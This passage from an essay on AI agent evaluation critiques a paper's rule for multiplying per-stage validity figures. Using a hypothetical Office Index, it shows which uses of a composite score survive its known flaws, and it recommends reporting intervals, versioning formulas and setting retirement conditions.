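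If an evaluation loses 30% of its validity at the first stage, 20% at the second and 25% at the third, at most 42% remains. The paper presents this as a conceptual limit, not a proved theorem. According to the paper, the real figure may be lower if models from one company generate the tasks, play the users and judge the answers, because they may share the same biases.

Multiplying the three values is correct in the special case where each V is the correlation between a stage's input and output, and each stage adds new, unrelated error. Three correlations of 0.9 then give an overall correlation of 0.73. But in the paper, V₁ is one minus a distance between two mixes of tasks, V₂ measures how closely simulated and real results match in absolute terms, and V₃ measures agreement between graders. These are different kinds of quantity, so it isn't clear what their product measures.

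The rule can also give a limit that is too low. Suppose agents' real success rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, and simulated customers lower every agent's rate by exactly 10 points. V₂ is then 0.67, so under the rule the overall validity can't exceed 0.67, even though the simulation ranks the agents perfectly. However, anyone who applies a pass mark to the simulated results will reject agents that should pass.

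The paper's estimates show how hard the rule is to apply. It sets V₁ for SWE-bench at 0.59 because better tests changed 41% of the leaderboard, but that percentage doesn't measure the distance between mixes of tasks. For τ-bench, a test of customer service, V₁ comes from airline tasks and V₂ from retail tasks. The paper calculates no overall figure for any of the five set-ups it examines. In four of them a fixed program checks the results, so there is no second grader to compare it with, and nobody has published the necessary figure for the fifth. A fixed program can be perfectly consistent and still wrong. For example, a program that searches for "Paris" in answers about the capital of France will accept an answer that says Paris is not the capital.

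Separate error figures for each stage help the builder decide what to repair. Comparing the finished index with people's judgments of real work is a better way to find the combined effect of those errors, because the comparison includes every stage.

### Which uses survive which failures

Salaudeen and colleagues argue that an imperfect test can still support a narrower claim. The Office Index illustrates this, because its failures matter more for some uses than for others:

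| Finding | Tracking progress over years | Choosing between A and B | Pass mark of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard error of 4.5 points | Usable when averaged over many agents | Unfit | Unfit for agents near 70 |
| Leader depends on the weights | Usable if all components rise together | Unfit without weights for the job | Usable only for agents that pass under all reasonable weights |
| Format matters more than ability | Doubtful, since agents may only be getting better at the format | Doubtful | Unfit |
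| Some tasks favour one family | Usable within a family | Unfit if the families differ | Needs a separate check for each family |
| Little gain over release date | Usable, but adds little | Slightly useful for agents of the same age | Depends on how agents near 70 perform |
| Two thirds of an optimised gain is lost on fresh tasks | Unfit once developers target the index | Unfit if one developer optimised more | Unfit |

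Tracking trends is the least demanding use because errors in individual scores partly cancel in an average. However, the remaining errors must stay the same over time. The trend is unaffected if every score is always 5 points too high, but it looks steeper than it should if developers begin to train for the index halfway through.

A pass mark is more demanding because it gives meaning to a particular number. An agent whose long-run average score is 66 would still reach the pass mark of 70 in a single test about 19% of the time. Even if scores didn't vary between tests, the insurer would need to know how often agents that score just above 70 make expensive mistakes, which a success rate doesn't show. Salaudeen and colleagues argue more generally that even a perfectly measured property can lead to an invalid claim if the cut-off doesn't fit the context or the consequences of getting a case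 wrong.

The order of the tests can also depend on the use. A company that only wants to predict clerical success could start with the prediction study, without asking what the index measures. If the prediction fails, the company can skip the other tests. If it succeeds, the company still needs the optimisation test before tying contracts to the score. Salaudeen and colleagues' framework also includes gaming as a consequence of using a test, but the remedies it lists are audits, ethical stress tests and feedback from the people affected, not an experiment in which a team tries to raise the score.

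### What to publish with the score

A user can check a score against a particular purpose only if its builder publishes more than the number. For A, the entry should give 76 with its interval of 67 to 85, the four component scores, the harness and graders, and the share of weightings that put A first. A company whose work depends on memory could then see that A scores 62 for memory and B scores 76. If people or AI judges grade any of the work, *Measurement Without Validity* would also require the builder to report a measure of their agreement, the minimum it considers acceptable, and the reason for using that measure. The paper surveyed 55 papers on agent evaluation, and 26 of them gave no agreement figure that corrects for chance.

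The formula needs a version number that changes with every new weight, anchor or set of tasks. When the builder moves the lower anchor for memory to 40, A's score falls from 76 to 69.7, below the insurer's pass mark, although the agent is the same. She should rescore the old agents, publish both versions side by side for a while, and tell users that a pass mark for one version doesn't apply to the next.

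*Evaluation Cards* (2026) reviewed 52 studies that recommend evaluation practices and extracted 730 items from them. Its framework covers the design, preparation, execution and reporting of an evaluation, as well as what happens to the evaluation over its lifetime. It left out agent testing because that field has only recently begun to develop its own practices.

The lifetime rules for a capacity score should include conditions for retiring it. The builder should set these at launch, before companies have a commercial interest in keeping the score. She might retire a version when the best agents come within one standard error of the maximum, when the score adds no information beyond release date and a plain average, or when less than half of the gain from optimising for the score carries over to fresh tasks. The Office Index already meets two of these conditions. Its builder could keep the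 old scores as a record of how agents did on those tasks, but she should stop rating new agents with this version and tell the insurer to stop using it.
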